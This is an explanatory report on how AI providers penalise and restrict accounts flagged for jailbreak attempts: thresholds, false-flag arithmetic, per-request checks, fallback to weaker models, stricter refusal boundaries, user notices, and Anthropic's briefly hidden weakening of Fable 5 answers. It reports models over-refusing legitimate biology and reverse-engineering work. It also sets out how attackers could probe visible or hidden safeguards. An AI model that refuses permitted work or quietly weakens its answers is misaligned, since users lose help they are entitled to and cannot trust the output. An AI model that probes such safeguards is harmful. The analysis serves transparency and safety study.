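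Anthropic's one-sentence published rule for API customers links warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". For the language app, this would mean that all 50,000 students count towards one total. If each student caused one false flag every five months on average, the app would collect 10,000 false flags a month. A low fixed threshold would make no sense for customers this large. Anthropic could use the share of requests that violate its rules, or give serious violations more weight, but it doesn't publish how it sets the threshold.

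Microsoft's tool for detecting potentially abusive users lets businesses act on abuse themselves. It analyses the content of a business's requests and the user codes sent with them, then lists the users with a detected pattern of abuse and gives each an abuse score. The language app could use such a list to suspend one student before the problem threatened everyone's lessons.

A small customer can be blocked with little warning, and removing whatever triggered the flag may not be enough to lift the restriction. Le (2026), who was using Azure credits for startups, complained on Microsoft's support forum of being unable to deploy any model. Azure had reported suspicious activity after one run, and Le had deleted the deployments involved, but the problem persisted for days. A Microsoft moderator replied that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked Le's Azure OpenAI resource.

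### What the other large providers publish

Google has separate rules for consumers and developers. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* guidance for consumers lists attempts to circumvent safety protections as an example of misuse. When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. Users who repeat the violation may lose access to Google's AI products or have their Google account restricted. An account restriction could be much worse, since the same account may hold a person's email and photographs.

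Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API give developers a more detailed sequence. A project that consistently shows suspicious activity may go to manual review. Google may then email the developer to ask what the project is for, limit its use, or suspend it temporarily. Permanent closure is a last resort for serious violations and can extend to other Google services. On its cloud platform, Google may also ask a customer for clarification, and may end access if the customer doesn't address the behaviour or if the abuse is recurring or severe.

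Microsoft similarly emails an Azure customer once it has confirmed that the customer has passed a threshold of abusive behaviour. The customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. Its rules on jailbreaking are the most explicit of the four and its rules on penalties the least detailed. SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" by name, and makes an exception for official testers and people with its written consent. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, the company may suspend or terminate an account at any time, without notice, if it determines at its sole discretion that the user broke the rules. For users in Europe it commits itself to having a "reasonable and valid basis". This describes what SpaceXSI may do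 under the contract, and in practice it may well warn people first.

People who use Grok inside the social network X must follow X's terms instead. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's 2026 terms list jailbreaking as prohibited misuse, which the comparable 2024 list did not mention.

Meta does publish a strike threshold, but for social media posts. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), a user with five strikes may receive further 30-day restrictions on creating content or lose the account, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. In the worst cases, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, one violation is enough to lose the account. Under Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, penalties should be proportional to the severity of the violation, the account's history and the risk to others.

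Meta doesn't appear to publish an equivalent strike rule for conversations with its AI. Its general terms allow it to suspend or permanently disable access for clear, serious or repeated breaches, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas found in May 2026 that the terms for Meta's Llama API let the company suspend access if it reasonably believed a developer had broken the rules, and didn't specify a notice period. The August terms for the newer Meta Model API also make developers responsible for their end users' compliance, according to ConductAtlas.

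| Company | Steps it describes | Warning or notice first? | Published number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Consumers: restrictions on AI products or the Google account. Developers: email, usage limits, suspension, closure | Consumers receive a notice of confirmed violations; developers may receive an email | None |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Email, then usually a chance to explain or fix the problem | Usually, except in severe or recurring cases | None |
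| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Suspension or termination | Not promised | None |
| Meta | Posts: warnings, restrictions, disabled account. AI chats: no specific steps | For most violations in posts | Five strikes for posts; none for AI chats |

A strike system suits posts better than chats. When Meta removes a post, it has decided that the post broke a rule, and it normally notifies the user, so both can count the strikes. Many chat flags come from a classifier and are unconfirmed, and users may never learn of them. A published limit on flags would be of little use to users who can't see how many they have.

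### How innocent flags add up

The real thresholds are secret, so suppose that a provider reviews any account that gets three flags in a month. Suppose also that an ordinary user sends 200 messages a month, all harmless, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. The user can expect 0.2 false flags a month, or one every five months.

If each message has the same independent chance of a false flag, the probability of none in a month is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 81.9%. The probability of exactly one is 16.4%, and of exactly two 1.6%. What remains is the chance of three or more:

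1 − 0.81865 − 0.16389 − 0.01632 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.1%, or one user in 900. On a service with a million such users, about 1,130 innocent people would reach the threshold every month.

Three flags are still far better evidence than one. The earlier assumption was that one message in 10,000 is a real jailbreak attempt. If 2,000 of the million users make all of these attempts, ten each, a recall of 80.6% means that nearly all 2,000 reach three flags. The provider then reviews about 3,130 accounts, and 64% of them belong to people who were trying to jailbreak the model. Only about 7% of the individual flags were right, so counting flags per account improves accuracy without any change to the classifier.

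A security professional who sends 2,000 messages a month might face a false-positive rate of 1%, because much of the work resembles an attack. That rate is plausible for a sensitive field, given that Astra and its safeguards turned away nearly 5% of benign requests in SecureBio's biology test. The professional can then expect 20 false flags a month and will typically reach the threshold of three within the first week. The chance of staying below it all month is less than one in two million.

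The provider would have to raise the threshold to about 36 to give the professional roughly the same protection as the ordinary user, but a real attacker could then set off 35 flags in a month without review. Since no single threshold works well for both people, a provider can do better by considering each flag's severity and the account's normal use, or by moving the professional into a verified-access programme with different rules.

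The figure for the ordinary user also understates the risk, because false flags aren't independent. A person who asks about a relative's overdose will probably send several messages on the subject, and whatever made the classifier misclassify the first may make it misclassify the rest. In a long chat, the classifier may also process the earlier messages again with each new one. A user who gets an unexplained refusal also tends to rephrase the question, which can add another flag for the same misunderstanding.

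In an extreme case, false flags would always come in threes. If the average stayed at 0.2 flags a month, the ordinary user would have one burst every 15 months instead of one flag every five. A single burst would reach the threshold, so the chance of reaching it in a given month would rise from 0.1% to about 6.5%, even though the classifier would make as many mistakes as before.

The service with a million users would then have to review about 64,000 innocent accounts along with the 2,000 real offenders. Only 3% of the reviewed accounts would belong to real offenders, which is worse than the 7% for single flags. Real flags are presumably neither independent nor so neatly bunched, so the true figure would fall somewhere between the figures for those two cases.

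The provider could remove most of this problem by counting each flagged conversation only once. If every burst stays within one conversation, an innocent user would need three separate misunderstandings in a month, and only about 47 of the million would have them. The provider would then respond more slowly to somebody who makes all their attempts in one sitting, so it would need another rule for that. None of these companies has published whether it counts flagged messages, flagged conversations or something else when it decides whether to penalise a chat user.

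## Does the model help less once an account has been flagged?

The model sometimes helps less once an account has been flagged, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have stated in writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states most plainly that OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. In other cases the model is just as willing to help, but the provider filters its answers more strictly, delays them, or has a less capable model write them.

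A single flag doesn't necessarily lead to any of these measures. Anthropic uses its stricter filter only for people who repeatedly break its rules, and OpenAI's triggers range from a high volume of risky-looking requests to a judgement that the whole account is high risk. The measures also differ in how much they block. A user under Astra's strictest setting should still get help with an ordinary request such as a pasta recipe, whereas in February 2026 a programmer whose work looked suspicious to OpenAI could apparently lose access to the company's newest coding model for all tasks.

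### A more sensitive filter

Anthropic has what it calls "enhanced safety filters" for repeat offenders, which it describes as an increase in the sensitivity of its detection models. This probably means a lower threshold for blocking. In the earlier example, an imaginary classifier let through a business owner's question about a web server at a threshold of 0.5 but blocked it at 0.3. If Anthropic lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 for that account alone, the owner would get no answer, even though Claude would be as willing to answer as before.

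Anthropic may remove the filters after a period of "no or few violations", but it doesn't say how long the period is or how many violations count as few. Allowing a few is sensible, because a more sensitive filter raises more false alarms, and requiring none could keep an innocent user under the filters indefinitely. How easily such a user can get the filters removed depends heavily on whether Anthropic counts every flag or only confirmed violations.

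An account's history may also affect how safeguards treat its requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says the company's work on its safeguards includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Anthropic presents this as a way to block fewer legitimate requests, which implies more leeway for trusted accounts and, by comparison, less for the rest. Anthropic doesn't list the signals. A record of jailbreak attempts is an obvious candidate, though that is a guess.

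A provider would want such signals because a flag is more likely to be right on an account already under suspicion. In the earlier example, about 7% of a detector's flags were right in ordinary traffic, compared with 89% on suspected accounts. A provider could therefore reasonably answer a message from an ordinary account and block an identical one from a suspected account. But the suspicion may itself rest on false positives. If it does, the provider's mistakes hurt the user twice, first when it blocks harmless requests and again when it uses those blocks as evidence about the next request.

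### Extra checks on every request

OpenAI's account-wide checks are the best documented of its measures. It described them in June 2026 but left them out of the July version of the same page. According to the June version, the content of a request or reply could trigger an extra check on that exchange only. A high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that looked risky could trigger checks on everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests about other subjects.

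The checks delayed answers that passed but didn't alter them, and withheld answers that failed. Users could also retry with Luna, a faster and less capable model without these checks, and OpenAI promised that the retry control would not switch models without telling the user.

Still, a monitor that reads more messages has more chances to make a mistake. In the earlier invented example, a slow safety model reads only the 2% of messages that a fast classifier passes on. If the slow model wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the harmless messages it reads, an ordinary user loses one message in 50,000. A user whose every message goes to the slow model loses one in 1,000, fifty times as many. The real increase would be smaller, because most of the additional messages would be about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

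OpenAI called the checks temporary but gave no fixed length. They ended once the temporary period had run out and recent activity no longer met the criteria, though new activity that looked risky could extend the period. That seems fair to somebody who tried a few jailbreaks out of curiosity and then lost interest, but it is much harder on people whose work keeps triggering false flags.

To get a sense of how much harder, assume that a provider lifts its checks after seven days without a flag. (This is simpler than OpenAI's rule, which depended on the volume of risky requests.) The ordinary user from the previous section sends 200 harmless messages a month, or about 47 a week, and 0.1% of them raise a false flag. The security professional sends 2,000 a month, or about 467 a week, with a false-flag rate of 1%. If flags are independent, their chances of a clean week are:

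Ordinary user: 0.999^47 ≈ 95%

Security professional: 0.99^467 ≈ 0.9%

The ordinary user would typically be free of the checks in about a week, but the professional would wait over five months on average, despite never having sent a harmful request. A thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked answer wouldn't shorten the wait much, because OpenAI said such feedback did not immediately remove account-level checks.

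OpenAI has a similar measure for people who use its models through another company's app. Chatbots normally display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the whole answer while it runs more checks, then either start displaying it or end the request. OpenAI describes this as an initial, lower-consequence step. A student using the language-learning app might wait much longer than usual for an ordinary grammar lesson to appear.

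A pause is poor evidence that an account has been penalised, though, because Astra's activation classifiers can interrupt an answer to any user, regardless of the account's history.

When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI can also restrict it without suspending it. It can apply a "more restrictive blocking configuration" or remove access to the most advanced biological and cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI hasn't published the settings for either. The stricter blocking might work much like Anthropic's more sensitive filter, or it might rule out entire topics. Without the advanced cybersecurity abilities, the model could still explain what a software flaw is but refuse to help investigate one.

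### A less capable model

OpenAI went further with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on February 5, 2026. This was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability, a level at which its own rules require additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this treatment as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

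OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes several safeguards, one of which sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber tasks. Automated classifiers identified this traffic by looking for signs of suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

OpenAI seems to have sent even harmless requests from flagged accounts to GPT-5.2. It told people with affected accounts that they could "regain access" to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its verified-access programme, and it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Neither statement would make much sense if only the suspicious requests had gone to the older model. A developer who tested a login page for weaknesses in the morning might therefore have had GPT-5.2 changing a button's colour in the afternoon.

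This also makes "a very small portion of traffic" less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI rerouted 0.5% of requests and spread them evenly over all developers, hardly anybody would notice. If the same 0.5% came from one developer in 200, each of those developers would lose the newer model completely. (The 0.5% is invented.)

The system card gives a rough idea of how much worse the substitute was. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The two were level on a set of professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI found the newer model more consistent in long operations, which is why it applied the additional safeguards. But rerouted users got GPT-5.2, a general model, rather than its programming counterpart, GPT-5.2-Codex, so they may have lost more on everyday programming than these scores suggest.

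OpenAI acknowledged that the system might catch legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked developers to report mistakes through a feedback command. It gave no date for automatically restoring the newer model to affected accounts, so a programmer who didn't want to verify their identity had no certain way to get it back. OpenAI said it planned to check requests one at a time because the programme might not suit everyone.

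It described a new version of its account-level checks for GPT-5.6 that June, so it hadn't abandoned them altogether. The new version was milder in that flagged users could wait for the stronger model's answer to clear the check, and moved to the weaker model only if they chose to.

### A model trained to refuse more

OpenAI built the stricter treatment into the Astra model itself. It trained Astra with a standard refusal boundary (the line between requests the model helps with and those it declines) and with more conservative boundaries that OpenAI can switch on.

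OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary "disallows most dual-use scenarios that are typically allowed under our standard safety policy". If the business owner's account were in this group, Astra might decline the question about the web server even if no classifier flagged it.

The standard policy already covers requests that OpenAI considers plainly harmful, such as help with stealing passwords, so the conservative boundary can only add restrictions on requests that OpenAI normally allows. An innocent user loses help with those requests and gains nothing. OpenAI presumably accepts this for the reason given in its threat model, which is that an attacker can build a harmful operation out of individually permissible steps. Those steps are harder to excuse when they come from an account that already looks like an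 attacker's.

Under the conservative boundary, the model refuses in its own words, whereas a stricter filter would produce a block. The model might refuse a more dangerous request from any user in the same way, so the user cannot tell from the refusal alone which boundary was in force.

OpenAI also trained a modified boundary for biology, which makes Astra respond more cautiously to a wider set of dual-use prompts. OpenAI says it can enable this boundary "in high-risk scenarios", but doesn't specify whether those include particular accounts. It probably does apply the boundary to some accounts, because its safety overview connects the trained ability with flagged users and doesn't limit the remark to cybersecurity.

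Astra scored 0.977 on OpenAI's measure of safe responses at the modified biology boundary, and 0.970 on dual-use prompts at the standard boundary. Each score measures compliance with a different rule, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the stricter, modified boundary changes almost nothing.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 dual-use prompts, the standard policy requires caution on 400 and the stricter policy on 800. These counts are made up, because OpenAI hasn't published how many more prompts its stricter policy covers. A model that scores 97.0% under the standard policy responds cautiously to 388 prompts. One that scores 97.7% under the stricter policy responds cautiously to about 782, which is about twice as many despite the nearly identical score. OpenAI reports that Astra needlessly refuses 2.2% of benign biology prompts at the standard boundary, but gives no such figure for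 the modified one.

Better figures are available for what happens when OpenAI trusts an account more. In tests of cyber red-teaming, which means authorised attacks meant to improve a system's defences, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 76.9% with the access given to verified defenders. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 8% and 66%. The level of access affected the results far more than the choice of model.

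A penalty would have a smaller effect in the other direction, because an ordinary user already gets so little help with red-teaming that a flag could reduce it by only a few percentage points. Most of the loss would be in milder security work that Astra usually agrees to do.

Users of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, may not face this measure. OpenAI said it had trained the adjustable boundary into Astra, while Sol and Luna have the GPT-5.6 safeguards. Those safeguards include account-level enforcement, so a flagged user could still face extra monitoring or a wider range of blocks.

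### When the conversation is the cause

A chatbot can become less helpful after a jailbreak attempt even if the provider records nothing against the account. A language model bases each reply on the text it is given, which normally includes the earlier conversation. If a user asks for ransomware "for a film script" and then asks how companies back up their files, the model may be less likely to answer the second question fully than it would be in a new chat, where the question would look ordinary.

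The same thing can happen with classifiers, which is why a conversation can fall back to a weaker model again after the user switches back to the stronger one. Anthropic suggests that editing the earlier message often helps, which presumably wouldn't work if a flag on the account were the cause.

Memory can carry the effect into a new chat, because Anthropic's classifiers also scan saved memories. Suppose a student has asked Claude to remember that she is writing a dissertation on how ransomware spreads. A week later, she opens a new chat and asks for help with a script that renames thousands of files. Ransomware also alters files in bulk, so a classifier that scans the note together with the request might well flag it. To the student, this would feel like a penalty on her account, but the saved note about her dissertation would be the cause.

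Earlier messages can weaken a model's resistance as well as make it more cautious. OpenAI tests for this by running its models, without their production safeguards, against automated attackers that can probe, read each answer and adjust their approach over several turns. For a given number of attempts, a model passes only if it resists every one. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

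OpenAI's "safety context" lets a remark in one chat affect the reply in another, so it falls somewhere between an effect within one conversation and a record on the account. OpenAI tested Astra with and without it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reported significant gains over earlier models on every set. These tests measure whether the model responds safely to people who may be in danger or may harm others, but not how often someone who once made a grim joke gets a more guarded answer to an unrelated question.

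A provider's beliefs about a user can also change the model's answers without any suspicion of misuse, and age is the clearest example. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, Astra follows stricter rules on topics including sexual content, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, and doesn't take part in romantic roleplay. If the system misclassifies an adult novelist as a teenager, ChatGPT might stop writing love scenes in character, and the novelist might suspect that this is a punishment for something in an earlier chapter.

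Astra followed OpenAI's rules for teenage users better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories OpenAI tested. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran both models with the protections for under-18s on, so the results don't show how either model's treatment of teenagers differs from its treatment of adults.

### When the rules change for everyone

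Some apparent penalties result from a new version of the model. GPT-6.2, for example, has tighter default limits on cybersecurity help for all users. Infobae reports that in one of the tests behind these limits, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who got help with a software flaw before the update and a refusal after it could easily have blamed their account history.

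A defender with the older kind of verified access might have received less help after moving to GPT-6.2 Astra, even with nothing wrong on their account. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals on that model only for a smaller group that it had approved separately.

Choosing a different model can have the same effect. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. The more capable Opus 5.5 passes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design back to Opus 5, so a toxicologist who upgrades could see a first fallback the same day. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's good scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

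This makes users' reports hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* collects several about reverse engineering, which means taking software or a device apart to learn how it works. One person claimed that OpenAI had banned their account after they used Codex to examine Samsung televisions. Claude Code users described refusals and safety warnings when they tried to decompile software, or turn a finished program back into readable code.

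Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that people should not face bans merely for reverse-engineering devices. Gogineni described the Codex blocks as largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. This is good evidence that the safeguards were catching legitimate work, but it doesn't show that earlier flags had made either company's model less helpful, since a classifier that misclassifies decompiling would lead to the same complaints from people whose accounts had never been flagged.

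A convincing test would send the same harmless requests from a flagged account and an unflagged one, using the same model version and fresh conversations without memory or files. If flagging doubled the refusal rate from 5% to 10%, a tester would need roughly 430 requests from each account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A user who reports three refusals in an evening may be right that flagging caused them, but that is too few to tell.

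The provider is in the best position to test this, because it can switch a measure on and off without waiting for anyone to misbehave. OpenAI's biology score at the modified boundary is a partial result from this kind of test.

### Which mechanisms are documented?

In the table, "documented" means the company has described the measure, "inferred" means the measure or its reach follows from what the company has published, and "rumoured" means the claim rests on users' reports.

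| Mechanism | What changes for the user | Trigger | How long it lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's enhanced safety filters | More requests blocked | Repeated violations | Until a period with few or no violations | Documented |
| Anthropic's account trust signals | Some accounts get more leeway than others | Signals not listed | Not stated | Documented; a role for past jailbreak flags is inferred |
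| OpenAI's checks on every request | Slower answers, some never shown | Many recent risky-looking requests | Temporary, but new activity can extend it | Documented in June 2026; unclear whether it continues |
| OpenAI's delayed streaming | The whole answer waits for a check | A possible violation by an app's user | Not stated | Documented |
| OpenAI's restrictive blocking configuration | A wider range of requests blocked | A review after the account reaches a risk threshold | Not stated | Documented, without the settings |
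| Codex rerouting | GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspected cyber activity | No end date given; verified access restores the model | Documented in February 2026; the effect on unrelated work is inferred |
| Astra's conservative boundary, cybersecurity | The model refuses most dual-use help it normally gives | OpenAI assesses the account as higher risk | Not stated | Documented |
| Astra's modified boundary, biology | More cautious replies to dual-use prompts | "High-risk scenarios" | Not stated | Documented; its use on flagged accounts is inferred |
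| Refusals of reverse engineering because of earlier flags | Codex or Claude Code declines the work | Unknown | Unknown | Rumoured |

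## What does a flagged user see, and what can be hidden?

A flagged user may see a notice, wait longer for an answer, or get a reply labelled with another model's name. Some flagged users see nothing. Most notices show that an automated system reacted to something, but not whether it was the latest request, an attached file or the account's recent history.

### What the notices mean

OpenAI published the wording of its biology and cybersecurity notices on a web page in June 2026. The July version of the page omits the notices, so their wording may have changed, but OpenAI still describes the same delays and withheld content. Anthropic's main notice appears when Claude switches models.

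| What the user sees | What it means | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| "This request requires additional safety checks" (ChatGPT, Codex) | An automated check is running, and the answer may still appear | That the user broke a rule, or that the account is under any restriction |
| "This content can't be shown" (ChatGPT, Codex) | The check ended and OpenAI withheld the content | That the request was harmful |
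| "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" (an older OpenAI notice, with a biology version) | Automated systems have raised several flags | That a person has reviewed them or found a violation |
| A notice that the model has changed, with a label on the reply (Claude) | A classifier flagged something the first model read, and a less capable model answered | That the user wrote the flagged text, or that the account has a penalty |

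The "multiple flags" notice sounds the most accusatory, but it is more informative than the newer ones because it shows users that the system has reacted to more than one thing. The notice about additional checks looks the same whether a single question or a month of activity triggered it. A user who sees it after asking about malware learns almost nothing about their account, but one who keeps seeing it on harmless requests, such as cake recipes, has better reason to suspect the account-wide checks that OpenAI described in June.

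In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher reports often getting "This content can't be shown" while debugging code or summarising results. The researcher's version of the notice also includes a line about verified access, which eligible researchers can apply for. Because the work was all in biology, separate checks on each request could have produced the repeated notices, so they don't show that the account itself was flagged.

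Software developers get error codes, which can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI returns the code "cyber_policy" when it has temporarily withdrawn access to its cybersecurity models. For customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, it can return the same code after blocking a single request. Anthropic's API returns "refusal" both for a classifier's block and for a refusal by Claude itself. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that an extra field can identify the classifier responsible, for instance as "cyber" or "bio", but is sometimes empty.

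People who use a model through another company's app may see even less. If OpenAI holds back an answer for extra checks and the answer fails them, no text appears, and the explanation is up to the app's developer.

OpenAI also does not promise to notify people of every enforcement action. Its *Transparency and content moderation* says the company "may notify you with details and reasons for our decision". In another forum thread, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer asks that each warning identify the request that triggered it and the rule involved, with a brief explanation. This would clearly help honest developers, but it would also give attackers a labelled example of what the classifier catches. There is therefore a case for naming the rule but not the request.

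Notices can also arrive later than the measures they describe. In February, when OpenAI was rerouting some Codex requests to an older model, only the latest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. The company expected to add the notice to the others within days.

### How Claude switches models

Suppose the business owner from the earlier examples asks Fable 5 for a working exploit, to prove that the company's own web server is vulnerable. Fable's classifiers flag the request. (They also check web search results, so the owner could trigger a fallback with a harmless question if Claude found a web page full of attack code while answering it.)

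Biology requests go to Opus 5, but according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, offensive cybersecurity requests like the owner's currently go to Opus 4.8. If somebody tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks the request without offering a substitute model.

Claude then runs the owner's request again on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The owner sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply shows that Opus 4.8 wrote it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. In that case, the owner can edit the message and retry, or apply to Anthropic's verified-access programme for cybersecurity.

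A classifier can also interrupt Fable partway through an answer. Developers who have switched on automatic fallback in Anthropic's API then receive the first part from Fable and the rest from Opus, with a marker between the two. If the classifier acts before any text appears, the stream starts with Opus's answer. The final usage record still lists both models, so a developer can discover the switch only by checking that record.

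Opus stays selected after a fallback in the Claude app, so it will also answer if the owner next asks for help with the opening hours on the company's website. If the owner switches back to Fable first, even that question may cause a second fallback, because the exploit request is still in the conversation.

Bricken and colleagues warn developers that sending the exploit request again has the same result, and advise them to stay on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. Five notices in one chat may therefore all come from one flagged request, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic has marked the account.

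On larger jobs, the switch may affect only part of the work. Claude Code can divide a programming task among several agents, each with its own conversation. If one agent triggers a classifier, that agent moves to Opus and the others continue with Fable.

Automatic switching is on by default. If users turn it off, the chat pauses instead of giving a substitute answer, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

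### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it restricted frontier AI development (work on the most advanced language models) as well as cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. Frontier AI development was the only one of these subjects for which Anthropic chose to weaken Claude's answers without telling the user.

Anthropic disclosed this only on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the blogger Simon Willison preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic originally wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model".

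Anthropic listed three methods for limiting Claude's effectiveness. The simplest was to modify the prompt, for instance by adding instructions that the user can't see. Another was to use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The last was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small number of extra or selected values instead of retraining the whole model. Anthropic didn't specify how much worse the answers would be.

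The restriction covered tasks such as designing chips for machine learning and building the systems that train large models across many machines. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models are likely to send more than average.

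Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 says the company worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction also affects people who would ignore the terms.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier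 research while hindering everyone else.

Anthropic backed down the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the company promised that users would see this "every time it happens". Developers using the API would also receive a reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

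By June 11, Anthropic had rewritten the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. It kept one section about the hidden version, in a chapter on the model's welfare, where it reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress. The prototypes show that making a model slightly worse at one subject can have unintended effects.

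The reversal dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Anthropic defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, since it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also have classifiers for a narrow set of frontier AI tasks, and users can see when these classifiers switch them to another model.

Anthropic's disclosure did not link the hidden limits to account flags. The limits depended on what a request was about, so a well-behaved chip designer could get weakened answers, while persistent jailbreak attempts that never touched on training AI would not trigger them. The episode still matters to flagged users because it showed that a major provider could invisibly weaken answers in a public product and had been willing to do so.

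### Should a provider ever hide a safeguard?

Anthropic defended the hidden version mostly as a way to release the model sooner. In its fuller statement, which Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic argued that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. It thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

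If attackers can find the edge of a rule by trial and error, the provider needs a wide safety margin, like the one around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Hiding when the rule is triggered lets the provider set the boundary closer to the work it wants to stop. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The claim about feedback holds up fairly well. Suppose a hidden measure reduces Fable's success on some programming tasks from 80% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an attacker would have to grade about 80 tasks with the measure on and another 80 with it off. With a visible notice, the attacker would know after one request. Hiding the measure means that each attempt to get round it takes much more work, though a rival AI company probably has the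 resources to do it.

But an honest researcher would need the same 160 graded tasks to discover a false positive, and would have less reason to look for one. Providers rely on users to report these mistakes. Anthropic asks people to send feedback when it wrongly blocks a request, and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. Users can't report a weakened answer they don't know about, so if Anthropic's hidden classifier had caught more innocent work than expected, the company would have lost one of its main ways of finding out.

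When a provider weakens some answers secretly, users also have reason to doubt the answers it left alone. Suppose 5% of Fable's ordinary answers are disappointing, and all of its weakened answers are. With 0.03% of traffic affected, Anthropic would have weakened only about 0.6% of the disappointing answers, so a typical user who suspected interference would nearly always be wrong. For an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, about 90% of the disappointing answers would have been weakened. A researcher who studies how language models learn might be in either position and couldn't tell which.

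An engineer who is wrongly flagged can look for help elsewhere after getting a refusal or a labelled substitute. If the service quietly weakens the answer instead, the engineer may build on it for a week and then spend another week looking for the fault. A hidden measure could therefore waste more of users' time than a visible one, even if it wrongly affected fewer people.

Anthropic's own choices make the case for secrecy look even weaker. It used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared catastrophic misuse, and hid only its safeguard for AI development. If secrecy were essential against capable attackers, one would expect the reverse. More likely, Anthropic used secrecy in place of the extra time it needed to make the safeguard robust. It admitted something close to this in its apology.

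Later events also favour visibility, because a visible safeguard apparently didn't have to stay crude for long. By September, Anthropic was listing frontier AI development among the subjects on which its classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no numbers and the comparison was only with its other classifiers.

Hiding the exact threshold for a flag is much easier to defend than hiding the flag's effect. A user who is told about a flag but not shown the score can still complain, use another tool or treat the answer with more caution, while an attacker learns only that the attempt failed.

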